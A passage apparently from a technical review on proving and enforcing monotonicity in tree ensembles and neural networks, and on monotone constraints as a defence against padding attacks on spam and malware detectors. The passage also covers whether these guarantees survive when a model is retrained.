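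Two of the ten LightGBM models violated monotonicity even though Sharma and Wehrheim had turned on the library's monotonicity constraints. Only the solver-guided test found the violations, after refitting the substitute tree 18 times on average for one model and 35 times for the other. Sharma and Wehrheim don't explain the violations. The cause may be a bug. Or, if these data sets had more than two classes, the library may have computed a separate score for each class and predicted the class with the highest score. The prediction could then fall from "medium" to "low" as a feature increased, even if every score rose, because the score for "low" could overtake the score for "medium".

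Even a very fine grid can also miss violations. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Its models predict whether the ground will slide sideways towards a free face, such as a river bank, from four features: groundwater depth, distance to the free face, slope, and peak ground acceleration (the strength of the shaking). One rule was that a model should not predict sliding at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face under weak shaking. Evaluating an unconstrained XGBoost model on 1.6 billion grid points, 200 values per feature, revealed no exception, but a solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The exceptions lay in a strip about 5 metres wide, and the grid points were more than 16 metres apart. This rule concerns the level of the score, not its monotonicity, but a grid could miss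 a narrow dip in the score along a directed feature in the same way.

Sampling is still a sensible first step, because many violations are common. When Kumar varied the shaking at 120 sampled combinations of the other features, the risk predicted by the unconstrained XGBoost models fell at some point as shaking increased in every combination.

### Encoding trees as a formula

To prove that no violation exists, one can translate the model into a logical formula and give it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of logic and arithmetic has a solution. The lender's tree from the section on boosted trees, before the clipping, makes a small example. Write $m$ for the number of missed payments, $e$ for self-employment (0 or 1) and $W$ for the tree's output. The tree is then the formula

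$$\begin{aligned}
&(m<1 \wedge e=0 \wedge W=-0.87)\;\vee\;(m<1 \wedge e=1 \wedge W=0.30)\\
\vee\;&(m\ge 1 \wedge e=0 \wedge W=0.87)\;\vee\;(m\ge 1 \wedge e=1 \wedge W=0.20),
\end{aligned}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". A model with many trees has one such formula for each tree, plus an equation that sets the score $F$ to the sum of the outputs.

Monotonicity concerns two cases, so the solver needs a second copy of everything, with variables $m'$, $e'$ and $F'$. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, then add the conditions for a violation, which here are

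$$m < m', \qquad e = e', \qquad F > F'.$$

For this tree the solver would return $e = e' = 1$, $m = 0$ and $m' = 1$, which describes the self-employed borrower whose value falls from 0.30 to 0.20 when she misses a payment. If the conditions have no solution, this proves that the tree is monotone in missed payments. One can also write the check as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each leaf has a variable that equals 1 if the case reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise, and the program minimises $F' - F$.

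Devos and colleagues used this method to confirm that constrained XGBoost models trained on the wavy data from the library's documentation were monotone. Questions that compare two cases can take a long time to answer, even for small models. For a 30-tree model trained on census data, they asked whether two people who differ only in sex could get opposite income predictions, each with a confidence of at least $p$. The answer was yes for $p$ up to 0.8 and no above 0.85, but for values in between the solver found no answer within 20 minutes.

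They also describe two ways to speed up the search. One removes branches that the question makes unreachable. The other splits the input range in two when the solver runs out of time and searches each half separately. Even an unfinished search can then prove that some parts of the range contain no violation.

### Why the general problem is hard

The difficulty comes from combining trees. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations of leaves. Most of these combinations are impossible because their conditions conflict, but ruling them out is the hard part of the check.

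Deciding whether a sum of trees can exceed zero is NP-complete, as Devos and colleagues note, citing Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three conditions.

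A similar argument works for monotonicity. Take a list of $k$ clauses and add a directed feature $d$ that is 0 or 1. Build one tree per clause that outputs −1 if $d=1$ and the clause is satisfied, and 0 otherwise. Add a last tree that outputs $k - \tfrac12$ if $d = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Raising $d$ from 0 to 1 then changes the score by

$$k - \tfrac12 - (\text{number of satisfied clauses}),$$

which is negative only if all $k$ clauses are satisfied. So a method that could quickly find a violation in any tree model could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

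This is a worst-case result, and many actual models are much easier to check. A single tree is always easy. With 32 leaves it has only 496 pairs of leaves, and for each pair one can check whether changing the directed feature alone could move a case from one leaf to the other.

### Checking one tree at a time

A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so one can avoid the combinations by checking each tree separately. Kumar compared the two approaches on an XGBoost model with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, fitted with constraints on three of the four features. The query on the whole model, with two copies of every tree, took 480 seconds to prove that predicted risk never falls as the shaking gets stronger. The 100 queries on single trees proved the same thing in 0.6 seconds in total. Both proofs cover only the shaking, but the same queries would work for the other two constrained features.

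For the unconstrained model, the solver took less than a second to find a site where raising the acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15 on the log-odds scale. Adding constraints to remove such violations cut accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%, a far bigger loss than on the credit data. Perhaps the unconstrained trees were using the four features to identify particular neighbourhoods, since all the sites come from a single earthquake.

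The per-tree test is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one tree steps up by 2 at the second missed payment and another steps down by 1 there. The second tree fails the test, but the sum steps up by 1 and is monotone. Constrained boosting never produces a tree like the second, so its models should always pass. Unconstrained boosting easily can, so if one of its models fails the test, the score may still be monotone.

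There is an exact test between these two extremes. As a directed feature rises with the others fixed, a tree model's score changes only at the thresholds where some tree splits on that feature. The score is monotone in the feature if and only if no jump at any threshold is negative. A tree that doesn't split on the feature at a given threshold $\theta$ contributes nothing to the jump there, so the condition involves only the set $T_\theta$ of trees that do:

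$$\sum_{t \in T_\theta} \big[f_t(\theta, z) - f_t(\theta^-, z)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ of the other features,}$$

where $\theta^-$ is a value just below the threshold. In the example, the two trees share a threshold, so the test adds their steps and the model passes. If the step down came at the third missed payment instead, the test would correctly find a violation there. The saving depends on how many trees share each threshold. It could be large for a small model with many distinct thresholds and slight for a large one whose library groups the feature values into a few bins. In the worst case every tree uses the same threshold, and the problem is as hard as before.

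### Bounds from an unfinished search

A solver that only checks whether a violation exists returns the first one it finds, which may be far from the largest. One of Kumar's rules was that a model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. He reports that his most heavily constrained model broke this rule by a thin margin, because the solver's counterexample had a predicted risk of 50.3%. But the acceleration in that counterexample was 0.46 g, and the range went up to 0.57 g. He had proved that the model's predicted risk never falls as shaking increases, so the same site under stronger shaking would score at least as high and possibly much higher.

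*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes VERITAS, an algorithm that looks for the largest violation. For monotonicity, it would maximise the score of the better case minus the score of the worse one. It builds up the two cases by choosing which leaf each reaches in one tree after another, and drops any choice whose conditions conflict. For each partial choice, it adds up the leaves chosen so far and assumes the most favourable leaf still reachable in every remaining tree. This total is never too low, so the highest total among the unfinished choices is an upper bound on the largest violation. A second version of the search completes some pairs early, and each completed pair gives a lower bound on the largest violation.

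The search provides both bounds at any time, and they get closer together as it continues. If the lower bound is above zero, the model has a violation, which the search can display. If the upper bound reaches zero, the model is monotone. If the search stops with an upper bound of 0.02, making a case worse can never lower its score by more than 0.02, which may be good enough for some purposes.

Devos and colleagues tested VERITAS on models with up to 500 trees, but with questions about the highest output for a single case. With 30 seconds per question, the gap between the bounds was at most half of the upper bound for over 95% of questions on three of the four data sets, and for 69% on the other. Bounds like these would often fail to settle whether a model is monotone. The largest fall in a monotone model is exactly zero, so the upper bound must reach zero to prove monotonicity.

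### Proving that a neural network is monotone

A network with ReLU activations is made of flat pieces, and its slope is constant on each. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$s(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is on, meaning that $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is positive, and 0 if it is off. The slope in feature $\ell$ is then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i a_i\, w_{i\ell}\, z_i.$$

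The score is monotone in the feature if this sum is never negative. Liu and colleagues find its lowest value with an integer program. The program is free to choose $x$ and the $z_i$, but it has to respect the constraints

$$l_i(1-z_i) \;\le\; w_i \cdot x + b_i \;\le\; u_i z_i,$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values that unit $i$ can receive in the input range. These force $z_i$ to be 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

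The network $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ from the previous section, which levels off after one missed payment, shows why the constraints matter. Its slope is $z_1 - z_2$, which would be −1 if the second unit could be on while the first was off. The constraints rule this out because any $x$ above 1 is also above 0. The lowest slope is therefore 0, and the network is monotone.

Solvers start with an easier problem, in which each $z_i$ can take any value from 0 to 1. If $x$ runs from 0 to 10, this version allows $x=1$, $z_1 = 0.1$ and $z_2 = 1$, and its lowest slope is −0.9. That is a valid lower bound on the score's slope, but because it is negative, it doesn't prove monotonicity. The solver then has to fix some of the variables at 0 or 1 and solve the parts separately, and the number of parts can double with each unit. It can stop once every part has a lower bound of at least zero.

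On a computer with 48 cores, Liu and colleagues needed less than 4 seconds to check networks with 100 hidden units. They consider exact solutions impractical when the problem has around 1,000 whole-number variables. Deeper networks are much harder to check, because the slope becomes a sum over all paths from the feature to the output. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 8,000 such paths, and they expect solvers to be unable to check one of that size within an hour.

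They therefore split a deep network into blocks of two layers and verify each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. As with the per-tree test, the converse is false, since two decreasing blocks in a row give an increasing network.

### Training until the proof succeeds

An ordinary network will usually fail such a check, so Liu and colleagues combine it with training. They add a monotonicity penalty to the loss, with weight $\lambda$:

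$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{\ell} \max\!\Big(0,\; -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell}\Big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the directed features. Only negative slopes add to the penalty. At each training step, the program estimates the average from 1,024 points drawn at random from the whole input range, so the penalty also acts where there are no data.

The procedure trains the network with $\lambda = 1$ and runs the integer program. If the proof fails, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 and trains again, until the proof succeeds. For deep networks, the penalty applies to each two-layer block. In practice they use a variant of the penalty with a small margin, because the version above always left the lowest slope slightly below zero. (The variant as printed would tolerate slightly negative slopes, which is presumably a slip.)

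Random points cover a range less well as the number of features grows. For a data set with 276 features, the researchers had to add a layer that compresses the undirected features to ten numbers. The loop also isn't guaranteed to end with a useful model, because a very large penalty can always push the network towards a flat score, which is monotone but worthless. This did not happen in their experiments, where accuracy was close to that of the other methods.

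The penalty approach has the advantage over non-negative weights that the network can use weights of either sign. In one network that was proved monotone, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs alone would not have shown that it was monotone. But the networks in the previous section that are monotone by construction also allow both signs, need no solver, and were at least as accurate on the same data. The penalty approach seems most useful when a team wants to keep its existing architecture.

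### Counterexamples in training and the monotone envelope

COMET, a 2020 method by Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, also uses a solver during training, but to find specific pairs of inputs that violate the constraint. The program adds these pairs to the training data with target values in an acceptable order, continues training, and searches again. The pairs are more informative than random points because the current network gets them wrong. However, the loop usually has no natural end, since repairing one region can create a violation in another.

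COMET's guarantee comes from a separate step at prediction time. Instead of the network's own score $f(x)$, the program outputs an envelope. The upper envelope is the highest score of any case that is no worse than $x$,

$$f^{\uparrow}(x) = \max_{x' \le x} f(x'),$$

where $x' \le x$ means no worse on the directed features and equal on the others. If a case gets worse, the set of cases $x'$ only grows, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope is the lowest score of any case at least as bad as $x$, and it is monotone for the same reason.

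Suppose a network predicts a 10, 30, 20 and 25% risk of default for 0, 1, 2 and 3 missed payments. The upper envelope is 10, 30, 30 and 30%, and the lower one is 10, 20, 20 and 25%. The upper envelope can only raise scores and the lower one can only lower them, so the choice between them affects how many people end up over a cut-off. A modeler could also use their average, which is monotone too.

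An envelope leaves an already monotone score unchanged. More generally, if some monotone function $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, then the upper envelope is also within $\varepsilon$ of $g$. The envelope is at least $f(x)$, which is at least $g(x) - \varepsilon$. It is at most the maximum of $g(x') + \varepsilon$ over $x' \le x$, which is $g(x) + \varepsilon$ because $g$ is monotone. The envelope is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of $f$, so it makes only small corrections to a nearly monotone network, which is why it makes sense to train on counterexamples first.

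Either envelope can spread one large error to other applicants. If the network wrongly gives a score of 90% to a combination of features that no real applicant has, the upper envelope gives at least 90% to every applicant who is worse on the directed features and equal on the rest. The lower envelope similarly spreads scores that are too low.

An envelope also requires solving an optimisation problem for every prediction. For a ReLU network, this is the same integer program that Liu and colleagues use to look for violations around a single case. The guarantee holds only if the solver finds the exact maximum. If it stops early and returns a bound, that bound might be looser for one applicant than for a slightly worse one, which could put their scores in the wrong order. The extra computation may be acceptable for a hospital that scores a few hundred patients a day, but probably not for a mail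 filter.

### How far the methods scale

The largest models in these studies are small by current standards, and most of the methods date from 2019 and 2020. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, check every feasible combination of leaves one by one. They found this practical for up to 25 trees on data with few features, although they tested properties other than monotonicity.

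Work from 2026 has made it possible to analyze larger tree ensembles, at least for related questions. Kumar cites a framework by Varshney and colleagues that combines integer programming with SMT solving and handles 800 trees. It measures how sensitive a model's output is to changes in its inputs, which, like checking monotonicity, involves comparing two cases. Kumar's own models had only four features, and he expects models with more features to need approximations. Even with four features, one query about a single case took 1,331 seconds for an additive model with pairwise interactions, whose encoding was much larger than that of the boosted trees.

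None of this is an obstacle for boosted trees fitted with constraints, because checking them tree by tree takes time proportional only to the number of trees. Unconstrained tree models with hundreds of trees and dozens of features are harder to judge, since none of these studies reports a monotonicity proof for one.

Fingerhut and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that exact solvers for neural networks still scale poorly with the number of neurons. Practical tools instead calculate an outer bound on each layer's outputs, and the errors in these bounds add up from layer to layer. For a new risk score, it is therefore easier to make the network monotone by construction than to prove that it is monotone after training.

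### What a proof leaves open

A proof holds only for the input range given to the solver. Kumar's range left out two of the 7,291 sites, one with a slope above the range and one with shaking below it. This is easy to fix for trees, because the score is constant beyond the outermost thresholds, so a range that extends past them covers every possible input. The integer program for networks needs finite limits, so a lender's proof for incomes up to $500,000 doesn't show whether the score is monotone for applicants who earn more.

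A range can also be so wide that it includes combinations of values that cannot occur, like some of the hypothetical patients in the bladder cancer test. The solver may then report a violation that will never affect anyone. Devos and colleagues let the user add background knowledge to exclude such cases, but a mistake in that knowledge could hide a real violation.

Rounding can also make a solver's result wrong for the actual model, because solvers calculate exactly, whereas XGBoost stores numbers with 32 bits, about seven significant digits. Kumar converted the thresholds to the same format and ran every counterexample through the actual model to confirm it. That check catches false alarms, but there is no equivalent way to confirm a proof that the score is monotone.

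Rounding errors in the sum don't invalidate the per-tree proof. Rounding can make two numbers equal, but it never reverses their order. So if every tree is monotone and the program adds the trees in the same order for every case, each running total for the worse case is at least as high as the total for the better one, even after rounding. The same is not true of a proof that relies on a rise in one tree to cancel a fall in another. If the rise and fall are equal, a rounding error could give the worse case a slightly lower score, though in practice this would matter only for cases right at a cut-off.

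The proof also does not cover the code that turns raw records into features, or any rules applied to the score afterwards. Suppose a score is monotone in both the number of late payments and the average number of days late. A borrower with one payment 90 days late then makes another payment 5 days late. Her count rises from 1 to 2, but her average falls from 90 to 47.5 days, so her risk score may fall even though her record has got worse. This would not violate the model's monotonicity, because one feature rose and the other fell.

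## Does monotonicity make a flagging system harder to evade?

Noise and confounding can make a feature push a score in the wrong direction. Spammers and malware authors look for such features, because adding one that lowers the score can get them past the filter. Suppose a mail filter adds 3 points for a suspicious link, subtracts 0.5 for each word that is common in ordinary mail, and sends anything above zero to the junk folder. A message with the link and two ordinary words scores 2, but with seven ordinary words it scores −0.5 and reaches the inbox. Many malware detectors still have this weakness, which *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces to a demonstration on spam filters by Lowd and Meek more than twenty years ago.

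### Why padding stops working

If each feature records whether, or how often, an item contains something, and the score $f$ never decreases when a feature increases, then adding material cannot lower the score. The addition changes the item's features from $x$ to some $x' \ge x$, so $f(x') \ge f(x)$. An item above the threshold therefore stays above it, however much harmless material the attacker adds and however well they know the model. To get it below the threshold, they have to remove something the item may need or make a more difficult kind of change.

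Here, unlike in medicine, the direction of a constraint depends on what an attacker can easily change. Using a common software library is not suspicious, but anyone can add one to a program, so its presence must not lower the score. The constraint thus excludes all evidence of harmlessness that is easy to fake, but evidence that is hard to fake can still count. For example, a feature can equal 1 if a program *lacks* a trusted company's digital signature, because an attacker can easily strip a signature but not easily obtain one.

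Most defences against evasion aim for a weaker property, local robustness. Testers check whether any change up to a certain size would flip a known case's classification, and report the share of test cases that no such change flips. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* that this share describes only cases like those in the test set. Malware changes over time, and attackers can choose cases unlike the known ones.

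The limit on the size of changes is also a problem. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that such a limit makes sense for images, where a person would notice a large change. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker can add as much as they like. Monotonicity covers every pair of inputs and additions of any size, so it also applies to malware that nobody has written yet. However, it only stops additions from lowering the score, and a new kind of malware may score low from the start.

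*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) argues that full monotonicity is too strong because it also prevents inserted content from lowering a harmless file's score. It proposes a similar property for malicious files only. But one can check that property only on files already known to be malicious, which brings back the problem with unfamiliar cases.

### A monotone malware classifier

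Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a detector based on this argument in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, using XGBoost's monotonicity constraints. Their data covered over 1.1 million Windows programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus vendors flagged it.

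They checked which way an attacker could easily change each feature, and dropped those that were easy to change in both directions. This left seven of the 13 feature categories and part of an eighth. They kept imported library functions and file accesses, since malware presumably needs the ones it uses, but dropped network addresses, which an attacker can change at will.

The original data had one feature for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. Switching packers would raise one of these features and lower another, so Incer and colleagues replaced them all with a single feature for whether a program used any packer.

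They trained on scans made before each of five dates and tested on the 40,000 scans that followed. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, with 1.0% false positives, while an ordinary classifier detected 74.6%, with 0.9% false positives. They call this 13-percentage-point difference in detection "the cost of security". But the ordinary classifier also had about twice as many features, so the difference reflects both the constraint and the dropped features. Testing an unconstrained model on the reduced features would have separated the two effects.

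They also tried flagging a program if either classifier flagged it. Both classifiers then needed stricter thresholds to keep false positives near 1%. In one example, the pair detected 73% of malware. The monotone classifier alone accounted for 56 of those 73 percentage points, and padding cannot reduce that share. An attacker might still evade detection for the other 17.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to the log of a running program. Each new line in the log can raise the score but never lower it, so a scanner can act as soon as the score passes the threshold.

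Microsoft began using monotone models in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues as the inspiration. According to a company blog post from around 2019, three such models ran in the antivirus part of Microsoft Defender ATP. They detected less malware overall than the ordinary models, so Microsoft ran both kinds together. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocked malware that no other model caught. This suggests that real attackers were using padding, but the post doesn't include a false positive rate or a total to compare the figure with.

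How hard the system is to evade also depends on how its models are combined. Microsoft feeds their scores into a further model. If padding lowers the ordinary models' scores, the combined score can fall too, unless a high score from a monotone model is enough to block a file by itself. Incer and colleagues flagged a file if either classifier did, which guarantees that a high score from the monotone one is enough.

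### Directions from the price of an account

Chen and colleagues extended the approach to features that attackers can move both ways. They used three data sets:

- 4,000 websites, half of which secretly used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, with seven features.
- 40,000 Twitter accounts, some of them spam, with 15 features.
- 422,672 web links posted on Twitter, some of them spam, with 25 features.

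They chose each constraint's direction based on how suspicious a value is and how much it costs to change. To measure cost, they collected 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names, and prices rose with the number of followers. They therefore required that the spam score never fall as the name gets longer and never rise as the number of followers grows, so a spammer who wants to lower the score through these features has to buy a more expensive account.

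Four other features had directions based on what spammers tend to do. The score could not fall if an account followed more people or if links made up more of its tweets (measured in two ways), and it could not rise as the account got older.

The price evidence only partly supports the direction of the name-length constraint. The reported price gap is between names of up to four characters and longer ones, but the constraint also prevents a 12-character name from scoring below an eight-character one.

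### Five properties and what they cost

An attacker can easily change eight features of the Twitter accounts, including the length of the profile description and the number of tweets. Monotonicity helps little if the attacker can move a feature in the favourable direction, so Chen and colleagues defined four further properties. They trained a set of if-then rules with a loop that, like the methods in the previous section, searches for counterexamples and refits the rules to remove them. The table shows the results for spam accounts.

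| Property | Requirement | Spam detected, % | Honest accounts flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain XGBoost) | – | 87.0 | 2.3 |
| Monotonicity (XGBoost's constraints) | The score follows the six directions | 86.7 | 2.7 |
| Monotonicity (counterexample loop) | Same | 83.2 | 3.2 |
| Stability | Changing one cheap feature to any value moves the raw score by at most 8 | 86.0 | 2.1 |
| High confidence | Changing one cheap feature never clears an account flagged with at least 98% confidence | 86.1 | 2.6 |
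| Redundancy | The cheap features form four pairs, and changing only one pair never clears such an account | 85.5 | 3.2 |
| Small neighbourhood | Changing every feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation moves the raw score by at most 5 | 83.9 | 2.5 |
| All five | – | 81.6 | 2.4 |

The accuracy figures imply that about half of the 4,000 test accounts were spam. The model using XGBoost's own constraints therefore missed only about six more spam accounts than the plain model, which could easily be chance. The model with all five properties missed about 110 more than the plain model. Some of that loss probably comes from its training method, which lost 3.8 percentage points when enforcing monotonicity alone, compared with 0.3 for XGBoost.

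How much protection the properties give depends on their thresholds. The stability property allows the raw score to fall by 8. If the logistic function turns that score into a probability, such a fall can take an account from 98% to under 2%, so the property offers little protection. The high-confidence property is more useful, but it doesn't cover accounts flagged with less than 98% confidence. Even the model with all five properties may clear a spammer who changes cheap features from two different pairs.

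On the mining websites, enforcing any one property barely worsened performance. A model with four properties (redundancy did not apply) still detected every malicious site, but false positives rose from 0.3% to 3.2%, or from about two to 19 of the roughly 600 harmless test sites. On the spam links, XGBoost's monotonicity constraints raised detection from 99.0% to 99.4% and false positives from 1.5% to 1.7%. The counterexample loop's models, each with one property, did worse, detecting 92.9% to 97.6% of spam links with false positives of 2.8% to 5.4%. Chen and colleagues don't report a model with all the properties on these data.

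Limiting the influence of features that are easy to manipulate can be better than dropping them. The model with the high-confidence property detected 97.6% of spam links, while a tree model of the same size without those features detected 79.9%.

Training took much longer with the loop. The median training time was 25 minutes for the websites, 29 hours for the accounts and three days for the links, compared with one minute for ordinary XGBoost. The loop can also fail to find a model that satisfies the properties, though this did not happen in the reported experiments.

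An alternative that takes less computation is to train a neural network to resist attacks by attacking it during training. Chen and colleagues trained 15 networks this way, each against attacks on one or more of the properties. Using the same kind of attack, they found counterexamples to at least one of the targeted properties in 13 of the networks. A stronger attack might also find counterexamples in the other two.

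Chen and colleagues wanted properties that hold when the data change, and they proved that theirs do. But their test of accuracy was less demanding, because they split all three data sets at random. The detection rates are therefore for new cases from the same period as the training data, with no attacker responding to the model.

### When padding lowers a feature

The argument against padding holds only if additions never lower a feature's value. Additions can lower shares and averages, such as the average number of days late in the previous section. For example, adding harmless tweets without links lowers the share of an account's tweets that contain links, but not the number of tweets with links.

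Gimenez and colleagues prove that padding fails if the score is monotone in the features and no addition can lower a feature. They also prove a converse, that any detector robust to a set of changes is a monotone function of suitably transformed features. The converse is of limited use because the transformed feature can be the detector's output.

Their experiment shows how much the choice of features matters. Some detectors used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes the proportions of different byte values. Others used 40 features chosen by hand because attackers can't easily lower their values. They used automated tools to disguise 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, then counted how many it still caught under all eight attacks.

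| Model | AUROC, EMBER | Still detected | AUROC, 40 features | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |

On EMBER, the monotone models were no harder to evade than the ordinary ones. On the 40 features, the monotone models resisted every attack, but so did the ordinary neural network, and the ordinary trees came close. Monotonicity raised the trees' observed robustness there by one percentage point and lowered their AUROC by 16. It does provide a guarantee, whereas the ordinary models were tested only against 60-second attacks and might do worse against a more patient attacker.

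Attackers can also replace one feature with another. If a program can call either of two equivalent system functions, swapping them lowers the number of calls to one and raises the number of calls to the other. Gimenez and colleagues therefore put a layer in front of a monotone network. The layer learns from examples of attacks to combine such features, for instance by adding the two counts. On EMBER, the full network had an AUROC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of the attacks. The guarantee covers only the kinds of changes that appear in the training examples.

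Judgements about what an attacker can't do may also be wrong. Incer and colleagues treated a trusted signature as practically unobtainable, but Microsoft describes several malware families that carried valid certificates, often because the attackers had posed as registered businesses. Incer and colleagues' list of trusted signers included only well-known ones with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones, so a newly invented business would not have been on it. Malware signed with a key stolen from a listed company would still have received a lower score. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

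### Android malware in 2026

Herzog and colleagues ran the most recent large test, on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year, updated them monthly, and reported results for the last 30 months. Their attackers hid malware by adding up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps.

Their own detector, MalSets, converts each text string extracted from an app, such as a requested permission, into a list of 200 numbers. It takes the maximum in each position across all the strings, then adds up these maximums using non-negative weights. With two positions, for example, strings with values (3, 0) and (1, 2) give maximums of (3, 2). Adding a string with (0, 1) changes nothing, while adding one with (0, 5) raises the maximums to (3, 5). Adding a string can never lower a maximum, so only the final weights need a constraint.

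The performance measure is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of malware detected and the share of flagged apps that are malware. The last column shows how much of the detected malware the strongest attack hid from the ordinary version.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Hidden from the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
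| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

No attack evaded any monotone detector. But the evasion rate counts only malware that the detector initially caught, so a detector that catches very little can also have an evasion rate of zero.

MalSets performed much better than the other monotone detectors, but only part of its lead comes from taking the highest value. When it summed non-negative values instead, which is also monotone, its F1 was still 36.3. Much of the lead probably comes from the training settings and from using every string instead of a fixed list of 10,000.

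Herzog and colleagues also let the attacker disguise all malware for the whole period, so that disguised samples entered the monthly updates. The ordinary version of MalSets learned to recognise many of them, with an F1 of 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how far the attacker went. The monotone version stayed at 38.4. The constraint lowers F1 by about ten points if no malware is disguised and raises it by two to eight if all of it is. Unless a large share of malware is disguised, it seems better to run a monotone model beside an ordinary one, as Microsoft did.

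### Honest users with suspicious features

If a harmless app has every feature of some piece of malware and a few more, a monotone detector must score the app at least as high as the malware, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% when it uses every string. With more detailed features, the constraint therefore puts fewer honest developers at risk.

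The constraints can also count against honest users. A local newspaper's new Twitter account may have few followers and post only links. It can't score below a spam account that does better on the six directed features and is equal on the rest. On a platform with a million accounts, 5% of them spam, the model with all five properties would catch 40,800 spam accounts and flag 22,800 honest ones. Plain XGBoost would flag almost as many honest accounts, 21,850, so the constraints are not the main reason for the errors. But they limit what can clear an honest user, since evidence that a spammer could easily copy no longer counts in anyone's favour.

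## Which guarantees survive when the model is retrained?

Herzog and colleagues updated their Android malware detectors every month, and no attack evaded a monotone version in any of the 30 months they reported. The monotonicity constraints were part of the model's form or of the fitting procedure, so they applied to every version. A proof about the first version would not have covered the later ones.

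A model with parameters $\theta$ computes a score $f_\theta$. Retraining replaces $\theta$ with new parameters $\theta'$. If $f_\theta$ is monotone for every possible $\theta$, then $f_{\theta'}$ is monotone too. Showing that the score is monotone for the current $\theta$ alone does not establish whether $f_{\theta'}$ is.

### What each method needs at the next fit

| Method | Is the retrained score still monotone? |
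|---|---|
| Network that is monotone at any weights | Yes, if the architecture and the feature directions stay the same |
| Lattice, or network whose negative weights the training program resets to zero | Yes, if the new training run enforces the same inequalities |
| Boosted trees with constraints | Yes, if every fit gets the same constraints |
| Monotonicity penalty | Not guaranteed, even with the same penalty |
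| Solver's proof for a finished model | Unknown until someone runs the solver again |
| Envelope computed at prediction time | Yes, if the program still computes it exactly |
| Curve or weight that an expert edited by hand | Not guaranteed, and the expert may have to repeat the edit |

The first row covers networks that store an unrestricted number and use its square as the weight. A team can retrain such a network from scratch, continue from the old weights or stop halfway, and the score stays monotone throughout. If the training program instead lets weights become negative and then resets them to zero, the guarantee depends on that program, and a team can lose the guarantee by moving the model to new training code. For networks that integrate a positive slope, a team also needs to check that the integral is still accurate, because retraining can make the slope change more sharply and the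 old number of integration points may then be too small.

For boosted trees, the constraints are a parameter of each training call, so a retraining script that leaves them out fits an unconstrained model. Column order also matters. In the example in XGBoost's documentation, the setting (1, −1) requires the prediction to rise with the first column and fall with the second. If these columns are missed payments and income, and a new data export puts income first, the same setting requires risk to rise with income and fall with missed payments. The AUROC would probably drop enough for someone to notice, as it did when Koklev reversed his constraints. If missed payments instead swapped places with an unconstrained column, the AUROC might hardly change. XGBoost also accepts constraints by feature name, which avoids both column-order errors.

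A monotonicity penalty affects only the training run that includes it. Liu and colleagues raise the penalty's weight until a solver proves the network monotone, but new data may require a higher weight, so the whole process has to be repeated at each retraining. Sartor and colleagues note that penalties are usually applied only at points from the data set, which does not guarantee monotonicity across the rest of the input range.

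A tiny change in the parameters can invalidate a proof of monotonicity if the score levels off anywhere, because a slope of zero leaves no margin for error. For example, the network $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$, where $x$ is the number of missed payments, is flat after the first one. If an update changes the weight of the second term from −1 to −1.01, the slope there becomes −0.01, and the score falls with each further missed payment.

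An envelope keeps the output monotone for any network it surrounds, so retraining requires no new proof, although the corrections will be larger if the new network violates monotonicity more. Hand edits are less likely to survive. If an expert redraws the asthma term in a pneumonia model so that asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, a model refitted on the same kind of data will probably learn the protective effect again.

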